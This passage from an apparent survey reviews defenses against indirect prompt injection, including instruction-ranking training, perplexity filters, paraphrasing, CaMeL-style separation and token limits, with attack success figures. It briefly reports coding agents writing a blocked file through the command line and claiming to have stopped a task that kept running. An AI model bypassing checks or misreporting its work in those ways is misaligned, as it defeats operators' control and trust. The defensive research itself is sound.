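The taxonomy also does not rank attacks by how well they work or how often they occur. Vassilev and colleagues said in 2024 that estimating likelihoods was outside its scope. The 2025 list of integrity techniques includes both knowledge base poisoning and emails that spread an injection from one assistant to another, without ranking them. Greshake and colleagues had shown the emails only on a mock assistant, whereas Zou and colleagues had measured a success rate for the poisoning.

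## Which defenses have been proposed and what they cover

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues proposed several untested defenses. One was to filter instructions out of retrieved text before the application's main model reads it. If the filter uses a capable model, the planted text can hijack the filter too. A simpler model not trained to follow instructions is harder to hijack, but it may miss encoded instructions. In their test with encoded text, Bing Chat decoded the message because the planted text included instructions to do so. Greshake and colleagues expected later models to decode such text without being told, which would widen the gap between what the main model can decode and what a simple filter can detect.

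Another proposed defense is a moderator, a second model that looks for signs of an attack without reading the retrieved text. A moderator might catch a scam, because a request for a password looks suspicious whatever the sources contain. To catch a false summary, it would have to compare the summary with the source, which would expose it to the planted text too. Some coding agents already use a model to approve or refuse their actions. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-0 by Default* that one of these monitors received text that the agent controlled.

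Greshake and colleagues found outlier detection the most promising proposal, but they still found it hard to imagine a foolproof solution. A language model processes text in layers, and researchers can read off a provisional prediction at each one. If planted text makes those predictions change from layer to layer in an unusual way, software could flag it.

In the 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, Vassilev and colleagues list three groups of defenses against indirect injection: training models to resist it, detecting it, and processing untrusted text before the model uses it. They warn that new defenses often look powerful at first but weaken when attackers adapt. Because none of these defenses gives full protection, they suggest that designers assume injection will happen wherever a model reads untrusted text, and limit what the model can do. Their list does not match defenses to the attacker's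 goals, such as causing refused answers, inflated costs or false answers.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to give some sources more authority than others. They usually rank the application's standing instructions first, the user's request second and retrieved text last. They create examples in which a document contains a command that conflicts with the user's request, and train the model to follow the request and ignore the command.

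StruQ and SecAlign are two versions of this method. Both put instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt. StruQ trains the model to produce the right response even when the data contain an injected instruction. SecAlign does the same and also trains the model to be less likely to produce the response the attacker wants.

The paper that introduced blocker documents tested both methods on 20 questions that each system answered without an attack. The table shows how often the optimised blockers stopped the answer. Each range covers three kinds of refusal that the attack was meant to produce.

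| Model | No defense | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 7B | 60% | 70–80% | 15–20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 25–40% | 5–10% |
| Mistral 7B | 25–35% | 50–65% | 5–15% |

StruQ made the optimised blockers more effective in eight of the nine comparisons. It worked better against blockers that just told the model to refuse, cutting their success rate from 40–70% to 10–25% on Llama 3 and Mistral, but it did not help on Llama 7B. SecAlign made both types less effective, and the refusal instructions then succeeded at most 10% of the time. The tests used only 20 questions, so one question changes a rate by five percentage points and small differences mean little. SecAlign can also make a model ignore legitimate instructions, and the blocker study did not measure its effect on the quality of ordinary answers.

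This training is poorly suited to stopping false answers like those in *PoisonedRAG*, because the poisoned passages contain no instructions and a RAG system is designed to rely on the documents it retrieves. The decoys in *OVERTHINK* contain instructions, so a model that ignored them would avoid the extra computation. But the attacker presents the decoy as a step towards answering the user's question, which makes it harder for the model to identify as a competing command.

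### How well current models resist injection

AI companies publish some injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The results vary greatly with the setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

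The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes newer coding tests. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card, gives an attack success rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resisted direct prompt injection well but did worse against attacks that came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In September, Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so the earlier rates may not describe the models people now use.

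The percentages above come from coding and computer-use tests, where the main concern is that an agent will carry out the attacker's task. None of them separately measures refused answers, inflated costs or false answers. A model could resist every attempt to hijack it and still use thousands of tokens on a decoy or repeat a false claim from a document.

A model can also score well on safety tests by refusing to respond. Reco, a security company, gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores in its own tests, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1%. Opus 4.8 usually explained what it had noticed and declined to follow the planted instruction. Either response stops an attacker who wants to take over an agent, but an attacker who wants to keep the user from getting an answer succeeds when the response is empty.

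### Marking, filtering and rewriting untrusted text

An application can mark retrieved text before passing it to the model, for example by putting labels around it and adding an instruction to treat everything inside them as information. This is easy to add and needs no retraining, but it works only if the model follows the instruction. Li and colleagues judged that rules written in a prompt meet none of the three traditional requirements for a security check: that nothing can bypass it, that nobody can tamper with it, and that its designers can verify it.

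Detection software looks for suspicious documents instead. One simple test uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens))

The blocker researchers used Llama 2 7B to measure the perplexity of about 680 blockers and 250 genuine documents. The blockers averaged 291 and the genuine documents 16. A perplexity of 16 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between 16 equally likely ones. Because the two averages are so far apart, a threshold would separate most blockers from genuine documents. The application could then drop the suspicious document and answer from the rest. If it refused to answer instead, the attack would still succeed, because a blocker is meant to prevent an answer.

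This test is suited to detecting blockers, but it is unlikely to catch PoisonedRAG passages because they are fluent prose. Decoy problems are also readable, and they contain nothing offensive or illegal. Kumar and colleagues tested their general-purpose decoy on three commercial or open-source detectors (Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard), and none flagged it.

They then tried two ways of changing the retrieved text. In the first, GPT-4o filtered out everything irrelevant to the user's question. In the second, a model paraphrased the text. The test used puzzles from MuSR, with both a general-purpose decoy and one tailored to each text:

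| Defense | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | None | 540 | 60% |
| None | General-purpose | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | General-purpose | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Tailored | 450 | 30% or 40% |
| Paraphrasing | General-purpose | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Tailored | 820 | 40% |

Filtering failed badly against the general-purpose decoy. The model still spent most of the extra tokens, and its answers dealt only with the decoy, which suggests that GPT-4o had kept the decoy and removed the puzzle. Filtering did eliminate the extra token use caused by the tailored decoy, but the attacker had mixed that decoy with facts the model needed, so removing it damaged the integrity of the answers. Kumar and colleagues report the resulting accuracy as 40% in their text and 30% in their table.

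Kumar and colleagues concluded that these defenses were largely ineffective. That seems too harsh on paraphrasing, which brought token use under the general-purpose decoy below the level without an attack and lowered accuracy by only ten points. The accuracy figures are unreliable, though, because the undefended attack apparently raised accuracy from 60% to 100%, which is hard to explain except as chance in a small sample. The token counts also leave out the filtering or rewriting itself, which the operator pays for on every question, attacked or not.

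An application can also reword the user's question, which defeats most blockers because they depend on the question's exact wording. With no blocker in the database, rewording caused 5% to 14% of questions in the blocker study to lose their answer and 6% to 10% to gain one. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo translated a question about the Hindu festival of Holi into Hindi, and Llama 2 7B answered as if it were about Passover.

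Rewording the documents instead cut the blockers' success below 10% in every case, but the operator would have to rewrite the whole database. Rewording would also do little to prevent false answers, since an accurate paraphrase preserves any false claim in the original.

Retrieving more documents reduces the influence of a single planted one. In the blocker-document experiments, raising the number retrieved from five to ten lowered the share of questions jammed from 66% to 51% on Llama 2 7B and from 39% to 26% on Vicuna 7B. The longer prompts sometimes exceeded the models' context windows. Retrieving more documents also weakened PoisonedRAG, but an attacker who can plant five texts may be able to offset this by planting ten.

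### Separating the planner from the reader

Vassilev and colleagues' advice to assume injection leads to a different kind of design, in which the model that reads untrusted text cannot decide what the application does. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a detailed version in 2025, called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the date of a dental appointment in an email and add it to the calendar:

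1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the email, extract the date, create the calendar entry.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs the date, it passes the email to a second model that has no access to tools.
3. The second model returns a date. The interpreter records that this value came from the email and keeps track of it in later steps.
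4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the origin of the data against the operator's policies. It can block the call if, for example, the program would send private information to an unapproved address.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's mailbox to a stranger, the second model may try to follow it, but that model has no email tool, and the planning model never received the instruction. Even if every model in the system is vulnerable to injection, the planted text cannot add a new step to the program.

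*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which examines how companies could use CaMeL, compares it with a sandbox, an environment that restricts which tools and files a program can reach. A sandbox that permits email cannot distinguish a legitimate message from one that leaks data, whereas CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from. CaMeL also works with models that a company cannot retrain. However, the paper argues that certain features of Python, such as error handling, make it hard to analyse a plan in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

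Such checks also need to cover every route to a resource. In the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, each tool had its own checks, so when the file tool blocked a write to a file, the agent could still write to it through the command line.

CaMeL controls actions and the movement of data, so it offers little protection against attacks that change only the text of an answer. In the dental example, planted text could make the second model return the wrong date, and the interpreter would then create the requested calendar entry with that date. If the user had asked for a summary of the email, the second model could write a false one, and the application would display it without breaking any policy.

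Injected text can cause refusals and excess computation in the same way. The second model might report that the email contains no date, or solve a long decoy problem before finding the date. Separation still limits the damage, because a false summary cannot trigger a payment that the user never requested. This design helps least in applications that only answer questions, because they have few actions to protect.

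### Limits on tokens, time and tool calls

Operating systems have long limited how much memory or processor time a program can use. Li and colleagues compared coding agents with a list of 116 operating-system mechanisms and found that 65 were missing, mostly protections such as resource quotas. They describe token exhaustion as a denial-of-service attack on a system without such limits. Tokens also cost money, so an agent can run up a large bill while the computer's memory and processor use stay normal.

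An operator can limit the number of tokens in each answer, the time a task may run, or the number of tool calls. Ordinary software can enforce these limits whatever the planted text tells the model. But a time limit is useful only if the task's process actually stops. In Li and colleagues' tests, an agent could report that it had stopped a task while the process kept running.

Token limits protect the operator's budget better than they protect the user. If the application in the *OVERTHINK* example about Mars stopped every answer at 2,000 reasoning tokens, the reasoning for a million attacked questions would cost at most $20,000 at the same price per token, instead of $106,240. But the model writes its answer after its reasoning, so if it is still working on the decoy when it reaches the limit, the user may get nothing. Kumar and colleagues note that users who run into token limits may pay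 for incomplete or empty responses. In such cases the limit makes the attack more disruptive for the user, much like the timeouts in the Bing Chat tests.

No single limit on reasoning tokens separates attacks from ordinary work. Without a decoy, Gemini 2.5 averaged 2,290 tokens on MuSR puzzles about assigning people to teams, so a limit of 2,000 would interrupt many legitimate answers. DeepSeek-R1 averaged at most 710 on MuSR puzzles even with a decoy, so it would rarely reach that limit. A cap on the application's total spending avoids this problem, but once decoys have used up the budget, the application stops answering everyone, including people whose questions didn't involve the altered page.

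Some providers let developers choose how much effort a model puts into its reasoning. Kumar and colleagues tested this setting on OpenAI's o1. The decoy raised average token use from 810 to 10,180 at high effort and from 350 to 4,940 at low effort. Low effort roughly halved token use under attack, but the model still used six times as many tokens as it did at high effort without an attack.

Two defenses were proposed without being tested. One sets the budget from the user's question alone, so that retrieved text cannot influence it. The other monitors the model's reasoning for work unrelated to the question, which could catch a decoy that leaves no trace in the answer. Many application developers could not do this monitoring themselves, because providers often hide the reasoning.

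Limiting users' queries could help defend against blockers, since finding an effective one takes thousands of queries. Vassilev and colleagues mention query limits as a defense against direct attacks and note that they can also restrict legitimate use. Query limits would not affect an attacker who writes a plain instruction or a false passage without first testing it on the system.
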